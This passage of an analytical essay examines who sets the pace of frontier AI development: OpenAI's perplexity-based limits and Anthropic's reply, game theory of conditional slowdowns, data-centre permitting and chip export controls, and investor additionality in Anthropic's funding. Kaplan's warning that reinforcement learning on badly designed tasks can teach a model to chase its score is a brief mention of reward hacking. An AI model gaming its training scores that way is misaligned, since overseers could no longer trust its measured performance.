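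Few outside the industry wanted to grant a waiver either. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports fears in Washington and among smaller companies that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. A narrower bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let companies share information about threats such as loss of control, which falls far short of an agreement on speed. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and Chinese state media called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back.

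Felstead points out that a law requiring every developer to stop at a given threshold would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Without such a law, companies could separately adopt the same limit. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing such limits on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Developers would commit to stay above a set perplexity until they could monitor AI well enough. Pachocki (2026) also published OpenAI's own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, though those figures would help competitors.

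On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. These limits could rise as safety methods and human capabilities improve, but passing each one would require proof of adequate safeguards. They disclosed that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other companies were applying similar standards. The proposal leaves open what would count as enough monitoring and who would check it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

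Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures, but doubted that perplexity could support a limit. Perplexity is measured after pre-training, so it misses what reinforcement learning adds later. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. Pre-training loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better, and the capability index combines results after all training.

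| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed tasks can teach a model to chase its score. He would combine several measures, including capability tests after training, outside auditors inside companies and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next. GPT-5 supports his main objection. OpenAI made a better model with less compute by moving effort from one stage of training to another, and it could do the same to get around a limit on pre-training.

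### What a conditional offer implies

An executive who offers to slow down if others do has admitted that the current speed is too high and that the company can reduce it. The remaining excuse for not slowing alone is the claim that doing so would achieve too little or make things worse.

Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. A sincere offer to slow down together implies a different situation, which game theorists call an assurance game. The table gives an illustrative value to each outcome for a company with one rival.

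| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 4 |
| We race, the rival slows down | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| We slow down, the rival races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that expects its rival to slow down still races, because racing is then worth 4 and slowing is worth 3. In the assurance game those two values are swapped, so the company slows down too. If p is the probability that the rival slows down, slowing is worth 4p + (1 − p) and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so slowing is better whenever p is above one-half. A company in the assurance game has a reason to race only while it distrusts its rival, so it bears some responsibility for reducing the distrust. Admitting evaluators and publishing training figures both help, because they give the rival something to check.

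The offer may also be insincere. A company that intended to race regardless could promise to slow down if others did, confident that nobody would accept. The AI researcher Gary Marcus suspected this of Anthropic's June essay, telling Outlook Business that the company wanted people to discuss an option it did not plan to take. Actions that put a company at a disadvantage, such as OpenAI's September pause, are better evidence of sincerity. Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. But Tech Trenches notes that outsiders saw neither the original start date nor the work the delay allowed, and that Anthropic decides for itself when the work is done.

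These steps also weaken the excuse, because both companies slowed part of their work without waiting for an agreement. The antitrust dispute doesn't explain why they did no more, since the Sherman Act's ban on agreements doesn't apply to a company that slows down by itself. Fear of losing ground to a less careful rival is a better explanation. That fear can justify keeping pace with rivals, but it gives a company that is already months ahead little reason to widen its lead.

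## Public officials who approve data centres, power and chips

Executives decide how much compute their companies want, but they can't build data centres without permission. A large site needs several approvals from people outside AI companies. Any of them can delay the site, and some can refuse it.

### The approvals a data centre needs

Most American data centres stand on private land, so state and local authorities decide whether developers can build them (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026, *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law*). In Elk Grove Village, a suburb of Chicago, the plan commission scheduled a public hearing on one developer's proposal. Another developer had to ask the village board for a special-use permit (Saxena, 2026, *NTIA Adviser Floats Data Center Guidance for States*). The city council of New Brunswick, New Jersey, stopped a small data centre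 less than two weeks after the proposal became public (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026, *Inside the Box*).

State agencies usually issue environmental permits. In Texas, every project needs a stormwater permit from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, and a project with its own power plant also needs an air permit. About half of the data centre capacity planned in Texas would generate its own power, according to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026).

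Connecting a data centre to the grid is often the slowest step. The utility and the regional grid operator check whether the lines and power stations can serve the new customer, while state utility commissioners set the terms on which it pays. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the rules of most regional operators. The head of NextEra Energy, the largest American electric utility by market value, told analysts that getting a connection takes five to seven years in some areas, according to S&P Global. Many developers therefore build gas plants on site, which makes them more dependent on the officials who issue air permits.

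State legislators set the tax terms for data centres. Developers can build without a tax break, but one can determine which state they choose. Texas waives its 6.25 per cent sales tax on qualifying equipment if the developer invests at least $200 million over five years and creates at least 20 jobs. On $10 billion of equipment, the waiver would be worth $625 million.

The United States requires an export licence for chips only when they are going to certain buyers and destinations abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, makes the licensing decisions. A company may need a licence to ship chips to a data centre in Malaysia, but not to one in Ohio.

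Statnett, Norway's national grid operator, can stop new connections across the whole country, and no American official has comparable power. It stopped reserving capacity for new data centres on 9 November 2026 and will not start again before August 2027, according to Rystad Energy's *Norway Hits the Brakes on Its Data Center Boom*. Projects that already hold reservations keep them. Developers had asked for about 34 gigawatts (GW), more than the 25 GW that the whole country uses at its peak, although only 0.8 GW is connected today.

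### Permitting and causing

A county board's vote to approve a data centre is a cause of its construction in the counterfactual sense, since nobody could build on that site without it. But the board only removes an obstacle to a project that the developer has planned and has the money to build.

Officials also differ in how much choice they have. A clerk who must issue a permit whenever the application is complete has almost no control over the outcome, while a city council that can change the zoning has a great deal.

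Some officials encourage data centre construction as well as approving it. Legislators who offer tax breaks give developers a reason to build, and President Trump has tried to make building faster. His July 2025 order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, made it a priority to ease federal rules for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, and offered federal land for them. Because these officials aim for speed, it makes more sense to credit or blame them for it than to credit or blame a clerk who only processes permits.

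Officials decide most approvals on questions other than the speed of AI development. In New Mexico, Nathan Small, who chairs the state house's appropriations committee, was an early backer of Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus for Oracle and OpenAI. He now supports a pause on new large data centres after hearing constituents' concerns about electricity prices and water, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). Kathy Hochul, the governor of New York, opposed a pause in May and ordered one in July. She said that 30 pending applications had convinced her to "step back and let the state take control", according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). Voters supported her pause by two to one, but only 2 per cent of likely voters called data centres their most important issue.

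Officials who favour data centres often have local reasons too, such as tax revenue and construction jobs. Officials on both sides are doing their job of looking after the people who elected or appointed them, but their decisions still affect the speed of AI development.

### When a refused project goes elsewhere

*Displacement* happens when a developer is refused permission for a site and builds the same capacity elsewhere. It is like replaceability, but for sites instead of people. If displacement is complete and immediate, a refusal changes which community lives near the data centre but does not affect the speed of AI development. A refusal prevents the capacity from being built only if the developer has no other place to build it.

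Developers prepare for refusals. Nieboer (2026), in *Election Aftershocks*, estimates that they already hold land for 272 GW of potential capacity, and expects them to look for more sites as approvals become harder to get. A refusal is much cheaper to get around before construction than after the chips have arrived. Before construction, a developer has spent less than $1 million per megawatt. Once the chips have arrived, a year without power costs $8.4 million to $14.7 million per megawatt, or at least $8.4 billion for a 1 GW site.

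An illustrative example shows how much a refusal might matter. A developer plans a fleet of data centres that would use 10 GW, and a county board refuses a 1 GW site that was part of it. The developer has a 70 per cent chance of finding another site, which costs it 3 months. Otherwise, the capacity arrives 12 months late. The expected delay to the site is

0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 12 = 5.7 months

In the meantime the developer has 9 GW instead of 10. If its compute triples every year, the time t it needs to grow from 9 to 10 is given by

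3^t = 10/9, so t = ln(10/9) / ln 3 ≈ 0.096 years

The lag is about five weeks at first, and it shrinks while the developer waits because the rest of the fleet keeps growing. After 5.7 months the full fleet would have been about 17 GW, so one missing gigawatt would leave the developer only three weeks behind. The lag ends when the replacement opens, although any experiments the developer could not run in those months will still be late.

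The 70 per cent chance of relocation depends on what other counties do. If they refuse too and the chance falls to 40 per cent, the expected delay rises to 8.4 months. One county, like one data worker, is easy to replace, but hundreds refusing at once would be closer to a strike.

### How much compute goes to frontier developers

Most AI compute probably does not serve frontier development, although the example assumes that the whole fleet does. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, other kinds of AI and services such as Instagram's recommendation systems.

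Frontier developers also use much of their compute to serve customers. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and half for customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If the other four frontier developers did the same, less than a quarter of the world's AI compute went to developing frontier models. If officials refuse a site whose compute would have been divided in these proportions, frontier development loses less than a quarter of that site's capacity.

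A chip shortage doesn't affect all companies equally, however. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips and can often outbid smaller customers when supply is short. Epoch AI thinks their demand is the most likely cause of a rise of about 30 per cent in chip rental prices in early 2026. Refusing a data centre may therefore slow a small company that never planned to use it, while leaving OpenAI unaffected.

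This protection may not last. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's supply triples. Within five years they would be using about 80 per cent. They would then have few smaller customers left to outbid, and delays to data centres would directly delay frontier models.

### Federal attempts to speed up building

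On 18 June 2026, FERC told six regional grid operators to justify or revise their rules for connecting large customers. The orders define a large customer as a new site that needs at least 50 MW and connects directly to high-voltage lines, according to National Law Review's *FERC Show Cause Orders on Large Load Interconnection* (2026). FERC wants operators to handle requests for power within 90 days, though some now take years, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. acts to accelerate power grid hook-ups for AI data centers*. In return, data centres would pay for the grid upgrades they need and might have to use less power when the grid is under stress. Laura Swett, who chairs FERC, called this "the biggest priority our country is facing".

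Even a regulator that wants speed must still apply other rules. PJM, which runs the largest American grid, proposed to cut power to large customers that did not bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

On 3 December Trump signed a law that changes environmental reviews, shortens the time for challenging projects, and limits who can sue. Neenan (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* that the law also requires new data centres to pay for the extra electricity they need or build their own supply. Experts who spoke to Liu and colleagues expect the law to speed up power line projects but do little about local opposition to data centres. Governors and legislatures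 keep most of their powers to delay a project.

### State and local attempts to slow it down

New York's pause lasts a year and covers data centres that use at least 50 MW. Hochul's office calls it the first statewide pause in the country. In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT stopped approving large new data-centre connections in August, and the environmental commission stopped issuing data-centre permits in September. The commission resumed issuing permits on 17 November, but Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a new pause from 19 January.

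After the November elections, nine states had a governor or governor-elect who had ordered or promised a pause on data centre construction. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) puts those states' planned capacity at 158.6 GW, 41 per cent of the American total. Voters also approved limits in 44 of 45 local ballots, by Nieboer's count. *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a Tom's Hardware report that towns and counties had passed more than 500 pauses by late November.

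The share of planned capacity in these states overstates what the pauses can delay. Most pauses affect only projects that still need approval, which Rystad Energy puts at 16 per cent of the planned capacity it expects developers to build. In August, BloombergNEF analysts said the first Texas pause put 20 per cent of the national pipeline at risk of delay (Walton, 2026, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*). In November, Rystad Energy forecast that a new pause lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 GW. The two figures are compatible because BloombergNEF estimated how much a long pause could affect, and Rystad estimated how much a shorter one probably would.

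If the pauses last another year, Rystad Energy expects 170 GW of American capacity at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW, a shortfall of 4 per cent. If compute were still tripling each year, the lag would be about two weeks. But the forecast has only about 24 GW a year opening in 2029 and 2030, and at that rate adding the missing 7 GW would take more than three months. The lag in compute is probably between these two figures, since newer chips do more with the same electricity. Most of the delayed capacity would still open by the end of 2030.

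The effect seems much larger in counts of blocked projects. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) found that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion from January to March. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) reports that it blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion in the next three months. The energy news company Heatmap counts only cancelled projects. Its total had reached at least $260 billion by the end of September, about half of it in the previous three months, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026).

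None of these totals subtracts projects that were later built elsewhere. If a county refuses a $5 billion project and the developer builds it two counties away, the total still rises by $5 billion, even though the project was only delayed. Many of the projects were also at an early stage and might have failed for other reasons.

Satellite images of building sites are a better check, because they also capture projects that moved. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed* (2026) used them to estimate that developers began building 8.4 GW in the third quarter, 28 per cent less than in the second but 55 per cent more than a year earlier. They began another 4.6 GW in October, the second-busiest month on record. The images can't show how much more developers would have started without the opposition.

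Other obstacles may matter more than officials' refusals. In February the data company Sightline Climate warned that up to half of the world's data centres due to open in 2026 could be late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) lists local opposition and shortages of power and grid equipment among the causes. Rystad Energy expects slow construction to delay nearly a third of the capacity due in 2027 and 2028 beyond its planned year, far more than the pauses will.

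The most lasting change may be the price of reserving power. From January, Virginia will ask large customers to commit for 14 years and provide collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or $1.5 billion for a 1 GW site. These terms mostly discourage speculative projects, many of which would never have opened, so they may reduce planned capacity more than the capacity that is eventually built.

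### Export licences for chips

Of the approvals officials grant, export licences for chips most directly affect how fast others develop AI. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, partly to limit what Chinese developers and the Chinese military can do with them. A refused export licence is harder to get around than a refused building permit because few other suppliers make comparable chips.

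Displacement happens here too, since a Chinese company that can't import the chips may be able to rent them in a data centre abroad. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop this, but it has stalled in the Senate. On 16 November the Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced chips going to data centres anywhere that supply significant compute to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries. Four days later Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. He has not explained how. Such a ban would also make refusals by American counties more effective, since developers could no longer move a project overseas.

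The formula from the example converts a shortage of chips into a delay. If compute triples every year, a Chinese developer with a third of the compute it would otherwise have is one year behind on compute, and one with a tenth is about two years behind. The developer's models may not be as far behind, because it can use methods that others have published. Epoch AI describes open models, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as not too far behind in quality.

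That gap doesn't measure the effect of the controls, because Chinese companies might have spent less on compute than their American rivals anyway. The controls could also have caused a delay that cheaper methods or rented chips then hid. To separate these effects, an analyst would need to know how many chips Chinese developers would have bought in an open market. The controls have also given China a stronger reason to make its own chips, so the delay they cause may be shorter in ten years.

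## Investors and the test of additional money

OpenAI and Anthropic have bought far more compute than their early sales could have paid for, and investors have paid the difference. But an investor speeds up AI only to the extent that the company would not have raised the money from someone else.

Researchers who study aid programmes and ethical investment call this condition *additionality*. The additional part of an investment's effect is the part that would not have occurred if this investor had stayed out. Kölbel, Heeb and colleagues (2020), in *Can Sustainable Investing Save the World?*, reviewed 64 studies of how investors change companies. They write a company's effect on the world as a product:

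company impact = q × A

A is how much the company does, and q is the good or harm each unit does. Their example is a company that sells 10,000 solar panels a year, each of which saves 3 tonnes of carbon emissions. An investor whose money lets it make 10 per cent more panels saves an extra 3,000 tonnes. An investor who persuades it to recycle old panels saves the same amount if each panel then saves 10 per cent more.

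For an AI developer, A could be the amount of research it does, and q could be how much each unit of research adds to its models' capabilities. An investor who pays for more research but persuades the company to devote a larger share of it to safety raises A and lowers q, so AI development could speed up or slow down.

Additional money lets a company do more only if a shortage of money is holding it back. Kölbel and colleagues found that this is more common among small, young companies and in countries with weak financial markets. Share prices seem to have little effect on how much large companies invest if they have been on the stock market for a long time. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about individual projects. If a project looks profitable, plenty of investors will pay for it, so one investor's refusal changes little, whereas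 an unprofitable project needs someone willing to accept a loss. The more attractive an AI company looks to investors in general, the less any one of them adds by investing.

### An early and a late investment

In a hypothetical example, one investor puts $1 billion into a large developer's oversubscribed round, where investors want more shares than the company is selling. There is a 98 per cent chance that others would have supplied the money instead. Another investor puts $50 million into a start-up that few people believe in, and the chance that others would have supplied that money is 40 per cent.

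additional money = amount invested × (1 − chance that others would have supplied it)

| | Late investment | Early investment |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Chance that others fill the gap | 98% | 40% |
| Additional money | $20 million | $30 million |
| Company's annual spending | $40 billion | $50 million |
| Spending the additional money covers | about 4 hours | about 7 months |

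The early investor adds more with a twentieth of the money. The calculation also leaves out time that the investment may save. If the start-up would have needed six more months to find another backer, the early investor saved it that time even in the cases where others would have invested.

However, most start-ups fail. If one in 50 reaches the frontier, those seven months average out to about four days per start-up. The field as a whole gains less than that, since rivals would have done some of the same work.

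The table also measures money added to one company, which can differ from money added to AI as a whole. If the late investor buys $1 billion of shares, the investors who would have bought them have to put $980 million elsewhere. If half of that goes to another AI developer, the late investor has added $20 million to the chosen company and $490 million to its rival. If the rival's round is also oversubscribed, the $490 million displaces other investors' money in turn. As with researchers, the total added to AI depends on how much comes from outside the field.

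### Why selling shares changes little

When an investor sells shares on a stock exchange, another investor pays for them, and the company neither gains nor loses cash. The sale can still affect the company through the share price. If the price falls, the company has to give up more ownership to raise the same amount of money, which raises its cost of capital.

Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that ethical investors raise the cost of capital of the companies they avoid by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. On a $1 billion project, that is about $44,000 a year. Ethical investors hold less than 2 per cent of American stock-market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies. The effect is tiny because the avoided shares rise and fall with the rest of the market, so other investors will hold more of them for a very small discount. Ethical investors would have to make up more than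 80 per cent of the market to have a significant effect. When companies joined or left a well-known index of socially responsible firms, their share prices hardly moved.

Other evidence is mixed. Kölbel and colleagues describe a study in which tobacco, alcohol and gambling shares earned 2.5 per cent a year more than comparable shares, which suggests that investors' aversion had lowered the prices of those shares. Another study found no visible effect from boycotts of companies in apartheid South Africa.

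The effect could be larger for AI developers, which have fewer close substitutes than a broad basket of companies and still sell a lot of new shares. Anthropic would have to sell about 11 per cent more shares to raise the same amount if its share price fell by 10 per cent.

When investors buy newly issued shares, the company gets the money. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising about $79 billion. Its co-founders sold another 24 million and kept the proceeds. People who bought when trading opened at $111.50 paid earlier buyers, not Anthropic.

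### Early money for DeepMind and OpenAI

DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, was close to the early case in the table. It had no product and aimed to build general AI, which most investors then considered fanciful. Its early backers included Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Their money was probably highly additional until Google bought the company in 2014 for a reported £400 million. Musk later said he invested to keep an eye on AI rather than to make money, but the sale ended any influence his shares had given him.

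Beyond supplying money, DeepMind's backers may have helped to bring about its main competitor. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors pledged $1 billion. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended giving it $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership and much less from the money. Its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The grant was thus mainly an attempt to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance.

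The grant may have raised A more than it seemed to at the time. It equalled 3 per cent of the $1 billion pledged, but OpenAI later said that it had received only about $130 million in donations. If that total includes the grant, Open Philanthropy supplied nearly a quarter of it. Nobody knows how much the board seat improved safety, because nobody can observe what OpenAI would have decided in those years without Karnofsky on its board.

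By 2019 OpenAI needed more compute than donations could buy, so it set up a company that could pay investors a limited return. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, almost eight times what donors had given, and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a computing cluster that Microsoft supplied and published the results in 2020.

Few others could have taken Microsoft's place, because the role required data centres as well as money. Microsoft also had an unusual reason to act. A month before it invested in OpenAI, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had warned in an email that the company was years behind Google in the scale of its machine learning. If OpenAI had needed another year to find such a partner, GPT-3 might have been delayed by up to a year, although Google could have built a similar model in the meantime.

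These are cases in which early money succeeded, and many similar bets failed. Returns also don't measure whether the money was additional. The University of Michigan turned an early $20 million investment in OpenAI into $2 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. That return reflects how well the university chose, but it is little evidence of whether OpenAI would have lacked the money otherwise.

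### The rounds of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's recent rounds look much more like the late case. In the table, the figures for the first two rounds come from AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and those for the third come from The Next Web. The last row adds the new shares in the listing to the $26 billion that six technology companies invested alongside it, and excludes the founders' sale.

| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Approximate share of the company sold |
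|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7% |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 8% |
| Spring 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 7% |
| November 2026 | $105 billion | $1.5 trillion | 7% |

Anthropic sold a similar share of itself each time, and the price of that share rose eightfold in 14 months. Much of the rise reflects its sales growth, but a company short of backers can't usually raise its price so quickly.

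Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer in Anthropic's listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. Nearly six-sevenths of the orders could have been withdrawn without leaving any shares unsold. Real demand was probably lower than the orders suggest, because investors often ask for more shares than they want when they expect to receive only some of them. Even so, if an ordinary buyer had dropped out, others would almost certainly have bought those shares.

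Anthropic also had little immediate use for the extra cash. thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still held almost $132 billion. Its immediate need was for compute. The money may have helped indirectly, because suppliers are more willing to build data centres for a customer when they can see that it is able to pay.

CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, planned to sell 49 million shares at $47 to $55 each when it listed in March 2025, but it sold 37.5 million at $40, raising $1.5 billion. Nvidia ordered about $250 million of them. The chief executive, Michael Intrator, told Bloomberg that the sale "wouldn't have closed" without Nvidia, and that the same was true of 27 other investors (*CoreWeave Whipsaws After Heavily Downsized $1.5 Billion IPO*).

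Taken literally, this gives each of the 28 a counterfactual contribution of the full $1.5 billion, which adds up to 28 times the money raised. That can't be true of them all, because the 15 largest investors bought 90 per cent of the shares. Nvidia's claim is more plausible, since it bought a sixth of the shares and its order may have reassured other buyers.

### Money that comes back as payments for compute

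Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with compute as well as money. According to Hindustan Times's report on Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, Amazon has invested about $18 billion and committed up to $15 billion more, and Google has invested about $23 billion and committed another $20 billion. In return, Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and, after a November amendment, $121.3 billion with Google. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) also lists a minimum of $44.9 billion for Microsoft.

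The Amazon contract runs to April 2036. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum by then, it must pay the difference, and it can cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Amazon releases its remaining $15 billion in three steps as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity. Google can make part of its funding conditional on revenue targets, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). Both investors therefore pay more if Anthropic grows faster.

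Amazon supplies Anthropic with money that any large fund could replace and data centres that very few companies could. Investors like Amazon probably speed up AI development mainly through the computing capacity they set aside for Anthropic. Some of that capacity would otherwise have gone to other AI developers, so it speeds up Anthropic more than the field as a whole.

Broadcom, which helps Google design its AI chips, also contributes through two deals worth $35 billion and $63 billion, in which a newly created company borrows money to buy chips and rents them to Anthropic. Under the second deal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, if Anthropic stops paying, the lenders' company can sell the equipment, and Broadcom covers any gap between the sale price and 72.5 per cent of the outstanding debt.

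Suppose the debt stands at $40 billion when Anthropic stops paying, and the equipment sells for $15 billion. Broadcom pays $14 billion to bring the lenders' recovery to $29 billion, which is 72.5 per cent of the debt, and the lenders lose the other $11 billion. Without Broadcom, they would lose $25 billion.

This promise may be among the most additional contributions, even though Broadcom pays nothing unless something goes wrong. Pension funds and insurers buy mostly highly rated debt. The first deal received an investment-grade rating, but the three main agencies had published no rating for Anthropic itself, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). Broadcom's backing therefore gave Anthropic access to lenders who might have refused it a direct loan, or would have charged much more.

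Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's rent as notes, a kind of loan that can turn into shares. The notes carry 9 per cent interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt instead of collecting in cash.

### What the commitments do to a later slowdown

By November Anthropic had committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for compute. If it stopped releasing more capable models for a year, it would still owe much of this money. Roughly 80 per cent of the obligations in an earlier draft of the prospectus were non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). The main exception was a deal with SpaceX worth up to $84.5 billion, which Anthropic can largely cancel with 90 days' notice.

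Anthropic's income is far less secure, because most customers pay for what they use. More than 80 per cent of the latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that the company told investors a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. If it released no new models for a year, many customers would probably switch to rivals, and it would still have to pay for compute.

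Some contracts would also become more expensive. If Anthropic misses the revenue conditions in its agreement with Broadcom, the interest on the notes rises to 13 per cent, an extra $1.7 billion a year if it has drawn the full $42 billion. Broadcom could also convert the notes into shares at 85 per cent of the market price, getting about $49 billion of shares for $42 billion of debt. Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* reports that a default could make much of the lease debt due at once and limit Anthropic's use of the notes to pay it.

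But Anthropic could afford a slowdown at first. Only $69.8 billion of its commitments falls due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised about $105 billion in November, so it could pay that amount three times over without selling anything. It also owes most suppliers only as they deliver capacity.

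The contracts require Anthropic to pay for compute but let it decide how to use that compute. It could stop training more capable models and use the chips to serve customers or study safety. That would protect its income for a while. The commitments are therefore a bigger obstacle to a long slowdown by one company than to a short one, or to one that all the leading companies join.

Dario Amodei argued on the day of the listing that the money makes restraint easier. He said Anthropic would not bend to business pressure in pacing its models, Hindustan Times reports in *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The new cash does give the company more time before it runs short, but it will lose that extra time if it uses the cash to sign larger contracts.

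There is little direct evidence that investors have prevented a slowdown. itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause under certain conditions in February 2026, the month in which it raised $30 billion. Jared Kaplan explained the change by pointing to competitors that were "blazing ahead". The timing alone can't establish that investors influenced the decision. In September, AI shares fell sharply after Amodei called for slower progress, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. Yet Amodei made that call two months before Anthropic's listing, when he had the most reason to keep investors happy, and OpenAI cancelled a planned model launch over safety later in September.

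### Which investors have influence

Investors who add little money may still affect a company's speed if they can influence its decisions. Venture funds usually have the most formal influence in young companies, where they often take a board seat and can refuse to fund the next stage. The funds that led Anthropic's $65 billion round, including Sequoia Capital and Altimeter Capital, had much less influence because Anthropic could choose among investors.

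Strategic partners have influence even without votes. Amazon's stake in Anthropic can't exceed 12 per cent and gives it no votes or board seat. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply much of Anthropic's compute, and their cloud marketplaces brought in 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic warned investors that such relationships could create conflicts of interest. Late chip deliveries from a partner could slow Anthropic down more than any shareholder vote.

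Sovereign funds invest on behalf of governments. GIC, which manages Singapore's reserves, led the February round with the investment firm Coatue. The Next Web reports that overlapping groups of sovereign and institutional investors back Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX. An investor that owns shares in all three gains little when one takes customers from another, so it has less reason than a founder to want one company to win. It might accept a slowdown by all three, though it would still lose money if the whole industry grew more slowly.

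Index funds buy whatever companies are in an index, and Anthropic could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100 in December. The funds will buy mostly from existing shareholders, which will bring Anthropic no cash but may raise its share price. Estimates that Kölbel and colleagues collected imply that if funds bought 5 per cent of a company's shares, the price would rise by 0.5 to 5 per cent. The effect on Anthropic's speed would be smaller.

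Public shareholders have almost no say in how Anthropic is run. Its seven co-founders hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on ordinary matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another share, which elects four of the seven directors, although thezvi thinks the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. At the offer price, an investor would have needed about $11 billion to buy 1 per cent of the outstanding shares, which would carry roughly half a per cent of the vote. Ordinary shareholders matter most when Anthropic next sells new shares, because the price they will pay determines how much of the company it gives up per dollar raised.

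## Rules for dividing a joint result

Replaceability and additionality measure one contributor at a time, by comparison with a world without that person or that money. A statement such as "investors account for a third of the speed of AI" instead divides one result among several parties. People use several rules for such divisions, and the rules give different answers even when everyone accepts the same facts.

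### A case in months of speed-up

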